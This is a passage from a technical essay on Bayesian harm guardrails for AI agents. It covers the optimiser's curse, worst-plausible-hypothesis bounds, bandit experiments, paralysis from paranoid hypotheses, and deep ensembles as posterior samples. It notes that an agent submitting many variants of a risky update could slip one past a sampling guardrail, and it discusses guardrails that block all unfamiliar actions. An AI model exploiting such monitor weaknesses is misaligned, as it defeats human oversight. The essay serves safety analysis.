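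The calculation works by pulling noisy estimates back towards the prior mean. Suppose true harms vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.02. The posterior mean then moves each estimate 80 per cent of the way back to 0.05. The lowest of 100 raw estimates averages −0.006, which is impossible for a probability. Its posterior mean averages 0.039, and so does the true harm of the chosen action.

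If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which action is best. An action with an estimate of 0.01 and an error of 0.04 has a posterior mean of 0.048. Another with an estimate of 0.03 and an error of 0.01 has a posterior mean of 0.040, so it is the better choice despite its higher estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the right option or to know what it is worth. The agent has to pick the right option, while the guardrail needs an accurate value for it.

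The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) ask where the probabilities in this solution come from. Sometimes they come from experience. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates priors from data on product experiments at Meta, and reports less bias than existing methods even when its modelling assumptions are substantially wrong. A company that tests products all year has plenty of comparable results to learn from, but it has few for an event such as the loss of its backups.

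The curse returns even with a perfect prior if the guardrail samples hypotheses, because sampling gives only a noisy estimate of the posterior mean. The update described earlier has an expected harm probability of 0.0287, most of it from a hypothesis with a weight of 0.02. If the agent submits 100 equally risky variants of that update and the guardrail scores each with 100 fresh draws, the dangerous hypothesis will be missing from the draws for about 13 of them. Those variants will get estimates of about 0.011 and pass the threshold of 0.02. With 1,000 draws each, about one of the 100 variants will still pass. One precaution that takes little compute is to score the selected variant again with new draws, since the new errors are independent of the selection.

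New draws don't correct a wrong prior. If the guardrail's hypotheses underrate some kinds of action, a search for low estimates will tend to find those kinds. *Decision System Engineering* lists a related effect in AI systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score from a learned model. As the number of answers grows, the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. The protection that posterior means offer also holds only on average over worlds drawn from the prior. For one fixed truth, *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) finds that even posteriors that adjust for selection can stay miscalibrated, however large the sample becomes.

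Ordinary training searches an enormous number of possible settings of the weights and selects one with low error on the training data, so the training error tends to understate the error on new data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) links the optimiser's curse to overfitting for this reason. Averaging over the posterior avoids basing the forecast on a single selected setting.

### Two results on neural networks

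Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network, so the calibration result doesn't apply directly to such networks. Two papers from 2020 and 2021 examined approximations to the posterior, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. If one multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region, where the score grows in proportion to the multiplier. An earlier theorem showed that, for almost every input, the network's confidence therefore approaches 100 per cent as the multiplier grows.

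Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around it. The score then has a standard deviation, which also grows in proportion to the multiplier. The approximation that Sadatsafavi and Riley use divides the score by roughly that standard deviation once it is large, so the growth cancels and the confidence levels off below 100 per cent. For a network with two classes, a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough. The limit is then at most

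1/(1 + e^(−k)), with k = ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average last-layer weights, and λ is the smallest variance that the distribution has in any direction. More uncertainty about the weights means a lower ceiling.

In the experiments, a network that distinguished two similar classes of small photographs was 98.9 per cent confident, on average, about random noise scaled up 100 times. The last-layer method reduced this to 50.6 per cent without changing the network's choice of class. With the same method, a ten-class network for handwritten digits remained 99.9 per cent confident about noise scaled up 2,000 times, but a distribution over the weights in all the layers reduced this to 55.6 per cent. The gains were also small on more realistic unfamiliar inputs. When a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles was given images of house numbers, the AUROC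 for detecting them rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

The researchers set the width of the prior partly by checking that the network was uncertain about random noise. Some of the network's caution far from the data therefore came from their choice of prior, much as the answer of 0.5 in the two-rule example came from the choice of equal priors. The theorem concerns extremely large inputs, whereas the key replacement was unfamiliar because of what it did.

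In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a far more faithful approximation can do worse than no averaging at all under covariate shift, when the inputs change after training but the right answer for each input stays the same. They set out to explain a puzzling result from long-run posterior sampling on image benchmarks. The posterior average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

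Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the network multiplies its weight w by zero and w has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

P(w, other weights | D) = P(w) × P(other weights | D)

The posterior for w is exactly its prior. Every sampled network has a random weight there, which has no effect until a corrupted image makes the corner pixel nonzero. The random weights then add noise to the later layers. Averaging doesn't cancel this noise, because the network is not linear in its weights. If the pixel is bright enough, the random weights can determine each sampled network's answer regardless of the digit. The same happens with any weighted combination of inputs that stayed constant in training.

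A single trained network usually avoids this. Training normally includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes unused weights to zero. The corner therefore doesn't affect the network's predictions, or those of an ensemble of such networks. Without weight decay, the unused weights would keep their random starting values.

Izmailov and colleagues compared the posterior average with single networks and with ensembles of ten. The posterior average did worst under changes that break up constant patterns, such as added noise. With fog or changed brightness on the digits, one version was no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. The posterior average also did worse with very small training sets. When trained on 50 digits, it was right 53.4 per cent of the time and the single network 66.4 per cent, but with 1,000 digits they were level. Sadatsafavi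 and Riley found the reverse with seven medical predictors. The results probably differ because a network has far more weights that a small sample leaves undetermined.

A model can be inaccurate without being overconfident. On photographs, the posterior average did better on average than the single network in both log score and calibration, but much worse than the ensemble in both when the corruption was severe. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a good method shouldn't become highly uncertain about an image that people can still recognise.

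As a remedy they proposed a prior called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". It gives the first layer's weights a large variance in directions where the training inputs varied and a tiny one where they didn't, so the corners barely affect the sampled networks either. This made the posterior average competitive with the ensemble on many of the shifts, though it still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast, for instance.

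It also didn't help in the experiment closest to the two-rule example. The researchers used images of digits with ten added pixels that matched the correct label in every training image but not in the test images. A network could fit the training data by learning either the shape of the digit or the position of the pixels.

| Method | Accuracy, fully connected network | Log score | Accuracy, convolutional network | Log score |
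|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 0.53 | 48.6% | 2.21 |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 0.53 | 73.0% | 1.04 |
| Posterior average, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 0.60 | 64.3% | 1.33 |
| Posterior average, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 1.15 | 64.4% | 1.45 |

With the convolutional network, a type designed for images, averaging over the posterior did much better than using a single network, and the ensemble did better still. With the simpler fully connected network, the methods had similar accuracy, but the posterior averages had worse log scores. EmpCov didn't help because the added pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

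EmpCov could even be dangerous in a guardrail. It treats features that never varied in training as irrelevant, which is sensible for the corner of an image. But no action in the company's log had ever discarded an encryption key, so EmpCov would have made the guardrail ignore that feature and allow the key replacement. The weight decay that protects ordinary networks from bright corners would have had the same effect.

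## Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis instead of the average

Averaging gives calibrated estimates across many worlds drawn from the prior, but the company is in only one of them. Suppose the format hypothesis, which had a weight of 0.02 in the backup example, is true. The update then has a 0.9 chance of making the old backups unreadable, while the posterior average is 0.0287. If losing the backups were rated at 500 units instead of 1,000, the threshold for asking a person would be 0.04, and the guardrail would allow the update.

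*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people whose accounts of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it acts on whichever member predicts the most harm, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one. Real hypotheses are not equally credible, so the paper uses the posterior to find a "cautious" hypothesis, one that is still plausible given the data and predicts the most harm. It proves bounds for two ways of finding this hypothesis.

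### A bound for independent data

The simpler rule comes from the paper's Proposition 3.3. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its probability of harm, finds the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its estimate. For the backup update, the products are 0.0007, 0.0020, 0.0080 and 0.0180. The format hypothesis has the largest product, so the estimate is its harm probability, 0.90. The hypothesis's low weight affects whether the rule selects it, but doesn't reduce the estimate afterwards.

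According to the proposition, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm once there is enough data. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The list can be infinite, but it must be possible to number the hypotheses, and no two of them may assign the same probabilities to the observations. Under these conditions, a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that the weight of the true hypothesis converges to 1, so from some point on it exceeds every other weight. Call the true hypothesis h* and the selected one h′. Then

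P(h* | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h′ | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h* | D) × harm(h*)

The left-hand inequality holds because h* has the largest weight, and the right-hand one because h′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(h* | D) gives harm(h′) ≥ harm(h*).

This argument works only once the true hypothesis has become the most probable one, and by then a guardrail could get the exact risk from that hypothesis alone. Before then, the rule can underestimate the risk. For example, if the format hypothesis had a weight of 0.005, with the difference going to the routine hypothesis, the compatibility hypothesis would have the largest product. The estimate would be 0.10 even if the format hypothesis were true and the real risk were 0.90.

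The more the hypotheses' predictions differ, the less data is needed to tell them apart. If the compatibility hypothesis is true, each update raises the natural logarithm of its odds relative to the glitch hypothesis by about 0.14 on average, and relative to the routine hypothesis by about 0.37. Starting from the original weights, it would typically need about seven updates to overtake both. But each of those updates has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the backups, so the company has about an even chance of losing them by then.

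The condition that no two hypotheses agree about the observations is a bigger limitation, because it excludes the encryption-key case, where the deletion and access hypotheses fit the log equally well. The rule can still be cautious there. If the deletion and access hypotheses have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it selects the access hypothesis and gives 0.9975. But if the access hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down than the deletion hypothesis, the deletion hypothesis has the larger product and the estimate is 0.0025. This is slightly less cautious than the posterior average of 0.0035, although the rule was designed to be more cautious than averaging.

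### A bound for changing data

An agent that learns from experience chooses its actions partly on the basis of earlier results, so its observations are not independent. Proposition 4.5 covers this case. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and puts a hypothesis on a shortlist if

P(h | D) ≥ α × (total weight of h and every hypothesis ranked above it)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The estimate is the highest harm probability on the shortlist.

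In the backup example, the routine hypothesis is always on the list. The glitch hypothesis has 0.20 of a running total of 0.90, a share of 0.22, so it is added when α is 0.22 or less. The compatibility hypothesis is added when α falls to about 0.08, and the format hypothesis when it falls to 0.02.

| α | Shortlist | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
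| 0.3 | Routine | 0.001 | Allow |
| 0.1 | Routine, glitch | 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.05 | Routine, glitch, compatibility | 0.10 | Ask a person |
| 0.01 | All four | 0.90 | Ask a person |

The estimate jumps at certain values of α. Lowering α from 0.021 to 0.019 raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.90 with the same evidence. At α = 0.1, the estimate is only about a third of the posterior average, even though it is meant to be cautious.

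The theorem gives some guidance on choosing α. Let δ be the probability of failure that the designer will accept, and let P(h*) be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The true hypothesis must still belong to a countable set, but the observations can depend on one another, and different hypotheses can make the same predictions about them. The bound covers all actions at once, including the one that looks safest out of a hundred, so the optimiser's curse doesn't invalidate it.

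The proof tracks 1/P(h* | D), which grows as the true hypothesis h* loses weight. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of this quantity never rises. For example, suppose the true hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.5 and the only other hypothesis gives it 0.1. If the two start with equal weights, the quantity is 2. If harm follows, the weight of the true hypothesis rises to 0.83 and the quantity falls to 1.2. If no harm follows, the weight falls to 0.36 and the quantity rises to 2.8. Both outcomes have a probability of 0.5 under the true hypothesis, so the expected value remains 2.

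The paper compares this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever rising by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by waiting for that rise and then selling. The chance is therefore at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight. Because α is smaller than this bound, the true hypothesis then stays on the shortlist, and the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true one.

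The main advantage over averaging is that this protection holds in each world the prior allows, not just on average. But it requires a very small α if the true hypothesis had a low prior probability. If the weights in the backup example are treated as priors and the company wants 95 per cent reliability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, to cover the case where the format hypothesis is true. At α = 0.01 the guaranteed reliability is just under 50 per cent, and at 0.1 there is no guarantee. The company doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it has to decide how low a prior probability the true hypothesis can have and still be covered.

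The paper also proves a bound that needs no shortlist. This bound is the largest product divided by δ × P(h*). In this example it would be 0.018/0.001, or 18, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Both cautious rules also depend on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose the designer replaces the format hypothesis with 20 versions that differ only in some detail of how the update fails, each with a weight of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.90. The posterior average is still 0.0287. But at α = 0.01 none of the 20 is shortlisted, so the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The largest-product rule's estimate also falls to 0.10. The designer would have to lower α to about 0.001 to restore the shortlist rule's estimate to 0.90. This could be a serious problem for a system whose hypotheses are computer programs, since there are a great many ways to write almost the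 same program.

Caution also increases expected harm when the weights are right. If nobody is available to ask, a guardrail with α at 0.05 or below would block the update, which is about 20 units worse on average than allowing it. The company should accept that loss only if it distrusts its weights, or if losing the backups would be worse than the 1,000 units assumed.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers compared the rules with averaging in the 25-step simulation already mentioned. It used a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it has to learn. Each of the ten arms had a random set of ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list, and each reward also included random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponded to a hypothesis,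 and the agent began with equal weights on all of them.

If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. A company faces a similar conflict when its profits are at odds with safety. The agent tended to choose arms with high expected rewards, and the guardrail removed any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold. If the guardrail rejected every arm, the episode also ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds. One of the four used the true hypothesis, which would not normally be available.

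| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis (cheating) | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the cheating guardrail |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but early deaths reduced it at a threshold of 0.1 |
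| Shortlist, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejected almost every arm |
| Largest product | Few | Low, as with a shortlist at low α |

The posterior average was competitive. At intermediate values of α, the shortlist rule sometimes had more deaths and less reward than the posterior average, and sometimes the opposite. The largest-product rule was very conservative, although the experiment violated its assumptions because the observations were not independent and different hidden lists could predict the same rewards.

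The researchers also checked how often the shortlist estimate was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and it guarantees 95 per cent reliability only when α is below about 0.00005. At larger values, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk from arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5.

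The experiment suited averaging unusually well. The researchers drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the posterior average was calibrated by construction. The case for acting on the worst plausible hypothesis is strongest when the prior is wrong, which they didn't test. They also computed the posterior exactly, which is possible in what Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes as toy settings. None of the guardrails was an ensemble, so the results don't show whether a posterior does better than an ensemble.

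### When every unfamiliar action looks dangerous

Both of these rules could make an AI too cautious to act. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this among its open problems, noting that some simple hypotheses may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions.

One hypothesis is that an action causes harm whenever a person would not understand it. People can only label actions they understand, so this hypothesis agrees with the ordinary one on every labelled example. If it takes only seven more bits to write down than the ordinary hypothesis, its weight is about 0.008, and further labels of the same kind won't reduce it. A shortlist rule with an α of 0.005 would then give a harm probability close to 1 for every action people don't understand. Asking a person wouldn't help much, because people can't judge these actions.

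With averaging, the hypothesis adds only about 0.008 to the estimate, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 can still allow the action. But if a catastrophe counts as a million units and asking counts as 20, the threshold is 0.00002, and the same hypothesis blocks every such action even with averaging. Averaging therefore keeps the hypothesis from blocking every such action when the possible harm is moderate, but not when it is the kind of catastrophe that motivated Bengio's proposal.

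Evidence could remove the hypothesis. If it gives a probability of 0.9975 that an action nobody understands is harmful, and the ordinary hypothesis gives 0.0025, then one such action that turned out harmless would cut its odds against the ordinary hypothesis by a factor of about 400. Confirming that the action was harmless is difficult, however, because the data contain only recorded harm, which may differ from actual harm.

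A guardrail can satisfy a safety guarantee by blocking every action, so such guarantees don't prevent paralysis. Ray (2026) makes this point in *What Can Be Enforced?* about a different technique, which sets a blocking threshold from past examples. That technique can certify a limit on how often dangerous actions get through, but sometimes only by blocking everything.

One reply is that the company could vary the strictness, using an α of 0.01 for anything that affects the backups and 0.1 for routine changes. This keeps the AI useful for low-stakes work, but it isn't a special advantage of a posterior, because developers can also adjust an ordinary classifier's threshold. It also doesn't help with high-stakes actions, where the strict setting brings back the paranoid hypotheses.

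Measuring risk relative to inaction helps with some of those hypotheses. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues makes this comparison using the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). A hypothesis that predicts disaster whatever the AI does also raises the estimate for inaction, so it has less influence on the comparison. But the hypothesis about actions that people don't understand predicts harm only if the AI acts, and log-odds can magnify its effect when the risk of inaction is low. Adding 0.008 to a risk of 0.0001 raises the log-odds by 4.4, while adding it to a risk of 0.05 raises them by only 0.16.

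### Learning from a mentor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit excessive caution. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, in which Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that learns to maximise a reward. The agent collects hypotheses, most probable first, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across those hypotheses.

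At each step, the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act. It samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of letting the mentor act falls to zero.

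They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. This holds even if nobody has defined the event for the agent. The proof uses a paranoid hypothesis that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both fit the data equally well before then, so their relative weights stay the same. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the paranoid hypothesis. This makes the worst-case reward for causing the event zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

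The hypotheses behind the paralysis objection are of the same kind. They make the agent careful, and the mentor can refute them by doing something new without bad results. For example, once the mentor has safely installed a certain type of update, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that the first such update ruins everything.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes a given new event is at most

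(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and c is the paranoid hypothesis's prior weight as a fraction of w. If w is 0.02 and the paranoid hypothesis takes seven more bits to describe, limiting this probability to 5 per cent requires a β of about 0.999992. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised w to 0.9, a β of about 0.9997 would be enough.

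The agent can outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time in the long run. But with enough pessimism, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. This limits how far a mentor can help with paralysis, because the most valuable actions of a very capable AI may be ones that no person would think of or dare to try.

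The probability that the agent asks the mentor for help eventually falls to zero, but the results don't show how long this takes or how many requests the mentor must answer first. The agent can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of hypotheses. The proofs also concern an agent that chooses its own actions, and nobody has shown that a mentor would provide the same benefit to a guardrail that checks another agent's proposals.

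Developers will want to relax the shortlist rule, as they would any strict threshold, which weakens the remaining reply that people should tolerate a hesitant system where delay does little harm. Relaxing the rule means raising α, and the guarantee disappears once α exceeds the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In the bandit experiment, the rule did about as well as plain averaging at middling values of α, so a developer who settles on such a value gets a more complicated guardrail with little benefit.

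More caution may not improve safety in practice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predicted consequences more influence over language-model agents didn't steadily make them safer. Using predictions to constrain the agents' actions sometimes protected against harm, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The constraints could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and they needed much more computation. These guardrails used a world model's predictions, not a posterior over many hypotheses, so the evidence is indirect.

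### Whether the true hypothesis is on the list

All these guarantees assume that the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 critique, argues that the guarantee cannot itself ensure that this assumption holds. To know that the true hypothesis is included, someone would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might arise, which is much the same problem that the guarantee was supposed to solve. The critique is a weak source, since LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but its main point is sound. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues similarly that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses a system represents.

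An example adapted from the appendix of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shows how the bound can fail. A guardrail has two hypotheses about how often a type of action does harm, 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. The true rate is 50 per cent, so the weights on the two hypotheses swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. The 60 per cent hypothesis will repeatedly drop off the shortlist, however small α is, leaving an estimate of 40 per cent, which is too low.

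A designer can make the assumption more plausible without checking the world model, so the critique goes too far in calling the guarantee circular. Bengio proposes leaving the size and form of the hypotheses unrestricted, so that they include at least any correct explanation a person could conceive. Cohen and Hutter note that their assumption becomes innocuous if the agent considers a broad enough class of computable worlds.

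But the guarantee gets weaker as the list gets longer. The prior weights must add up to 1, so a broader list leaves less weight for the true hypothesis. α then has to fall in proportion. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, its prior weight is about 10^−30 under a prior that halves with each bit. A 95 per cent guarantee from the start then needs an α of about 4 × 10^−32, which would put a huge number of paranoid hypotheses on the shortlist. Good early data could raise the true hypothesis's weight before the guardrail goes into use, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, but only relative to hypotheses that predict those data differently.

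*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use to imagine what could go wrong before doing something risky. Such bounds might not require any single hypothesis to describe the whole world correctly, but nobody has derived one yet. The paper also warns that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior. A hypothesis with a tiny weight hardly affects most averages but can determine the worst case, so the guardrail has to find it every time.

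## An ensemble as a small sample from the posterior

A deep ensemble contains only a few hypotheses, so it can easily miss one with a posterior weight of 0.02. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which put a prior on a network's weights and try to compute the posterior.

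Their recipe starts several copies of one network, five by default, from different random weights. Each copy trains on the whole dataset in its own random order, with a loss such as the log score that rewards accurate probabilities. An optional step adds slightly altered examples, chosen to raise the loss, which smooths the forecasts around each training point. The ensemble then takes a plain average:

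P(harm | a) = (1/N) × Σ_i P(harm | a, θ_i)

Here N is the number of networks and θ_i is the set of weights that network i ended up with.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, an older way to make the members of an ensemble differ, but this made the results worse. A resample the same size as the original data contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, so each network in the company's guardrail would train on about 190 of the 300 harmful actions.

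For a yes-or-no harm, the ensemble's formula is the same as the Monte Carlo estimate of expected harm. The only difference is that the Monte Carlo estimate draws its hypotheses from the posterior, while the ensemble gets them by training. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) compares the two formulas and notes that the Monte Carlo average approximates an average over the whole posterior, which nobody can compute, while the ensemble's average is exact for the networks it has.

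Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not think of their method as Bayesian. As data arrive, a posterior gradually settles on the best single hypothesis, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members, which can help when none of them is true. The posterior eventually let through the earlier update with a true harm rate of 3 per cent. An equal mix of the 1 per cent and 10 per cent hypotheses would have kept the estimate at 0.055, which is too high but would have sent every update to a person.

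### The argument that a posterior adds little

The forum commenter who recast Bengio's proposal as an estimate of expected harm also gave a reason to expect no gain over ensembling. The commenter argued that training a network from a random start is roughly the same as drawing one hypothesis from the posterior. Five networks are then five independent draws, and their average is unlikely to be far from the average over the whole posterior. If so, computing the posterior exactly probably wouldn't change the estimate much.

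The commenter relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expected value. For N draws and any margin t,

P(posterior average ≥ ensemble average + t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2N), which is 0.55 for five networks. If their average is 0.0025, the company can conclude only that the posterior average is below about 0.55, with 95 per cent confidence.

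According to the commenter, such bounds stop being useful for probabilities below about 1/N. But Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of N, so it is much wider than that. A limit near 1/N comes from another bound, which applies when every network reports a harm probability of zero. If the posterior average is m, then hypotheses that predict some harm must have a total weight of at least m, because none of them can contribute more than its own weight. A single draw misses all of them with a probability of at most 1 − m, and N draws do so with a probability of at most (1 − m)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest posterior average that is still plausible:

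m = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N when N is large

| Networks | Hoeffding margin | Highest plausible posterior average if all report zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 3% |

The company would need 149 networks, all outputting zero, to be 95 per cent confident that the posterior average is below its referral threshold of 0.02.

Both bounds also assume that the choice of action did not depend on the networks' answers. If the agent considers 100 actions and proposes the one that the ensemble rates safest, the bound must hold for all 100 actions at once. This raises it from 45 to 78 per cent for five networks and from 3 to 7 per cent for 100 networks.

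These are worst cases, and the typical error is smaller. The backup update, whose posterior average of 0.0287 was above the threshold, shows what sampling does in a less extreme case. Suppose that each network really is a draw from the four hypotheses:

| Networks | Chance of missing the format hypothesis | Chance of allowing the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 67% | 62% |
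| 100 | 13% | 28% |

Five networks allow the update 59 per cent of the time, although the full posterior would refer it. At 8.7 units per mistake, the company loses about 5.1 units on average. Going from five networks to 20 makes the decision slightly worse. In a group of five, one network that has learned the compatibility hypothesis is enough to lift the average just above 0.02, but a group of 20 needs four such networks.

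An ensemble's sampling errors also persist. A guardrail that samples from the posterior can draw new hypotheses for every action, so it misses the dangerous one only some of the time. An ensemble keeps the same members until someone retrains it. If none of the five has learned the format hypothesis, the guardrail will misjudge every update of this kind.

### Whether rare hypotheses are worth finding

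The commenter accepted that a small ensemble can't resolve very low probabilities, but thought this would rarely matter. At such low weights, the posterior will always include hypotheses that raise false alarms, such as the hypothesis that an action causes harm whenever a person wouldn't understand it. The exact posterior would then assign some probability of harm to every unfamiliar action, so the extra precision wouldn't help.

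This reply is convincing for an ensemble of a hundred networks but weak for an ensemble of five. In the earlier example, the spurious hypothesis added about 0.008 to the estimate. An ensemble of N members has a resolution of 1/N, so it would need over a hundred members to come close to that figure. An ensemble of five can't resolve a wide range of probabilities that the spurious alarm doesn't obscure, including the 0.02 of the format hypothesis. The reply is also stronger for catastrophes, where the threshold may be far below 0.008.

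Rare hypotheses also need not make a guardrail that averages over hypotheses block every action. A researcher who defended Bengio's programme in another forum discussion gave the example of a building chosen at random. Any particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door. Similarly, an action may be harmless under nearly all of a million improbable hypotheses about a server.

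The sceptical commenter also asked why Bayesian methods weren't already in wide use if they beat ensembles. The obvious answer is that computing a posterior over a large network is intractable. The commenter replied that it is feasible for a small classifier that takes a large network's internal features as its input, and that this would probably bring most of the benefit. Another participant recalled an unpublished attempt from 2021 that did no better than ensembling, though this is hearsay. Using small classifiers also makes big ensembles practical, since 149 of them take far less compute than 149 large networks. But they would all depend on the same features, so none could learn about a hazard that those features don't represent.

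### Whether trained networks are draws from the posterior

The sampling bounds hold only if training draws from the posterior, which is roughly how researchers often describe it. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) presents ensembles as an approximate Bayesian method under stated assumptions, and *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) treats the members as draws from different peaks of the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studied the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. With a constant step size, the weights keep moving around an optimum, and with the right settings the distribution of their positions approximates the posterior there. But this result applies only near one optimum, and an ensemble depends on which optimum each network reaches.

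The best evidence that training resembles posterior sampling comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a small network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and recorded how each trained copy labelled 100 further images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images. They then estimated the posterior probability of each labelling, which is how often it would arise if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted all the training images, approximating the network as infinitely wide.

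The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both procedures, and the two probabilities for each labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and with several training algorithms. They describe the remaining differences as second-order effects that depend on settings such as the batch size.

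However, an error of a factor of ten is too large for a guardrail. If training found the format hypothesis a tenth as often as its posterior weight implies, and the routine hypothesis correspondingly more often, even an infinitely large ensemble would estimate 0.0125 for the backup update, and the guardrail would allow it.

The experiment also compared networks only on familiar inputs. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to the 100 test images, which came from the same collection as the training images. By that standard, the deletion and access hypotheses would count as one function, because they agree about every action that resembles those in the log. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often training produces each of the functions that differ only on unfamiliar inputs.

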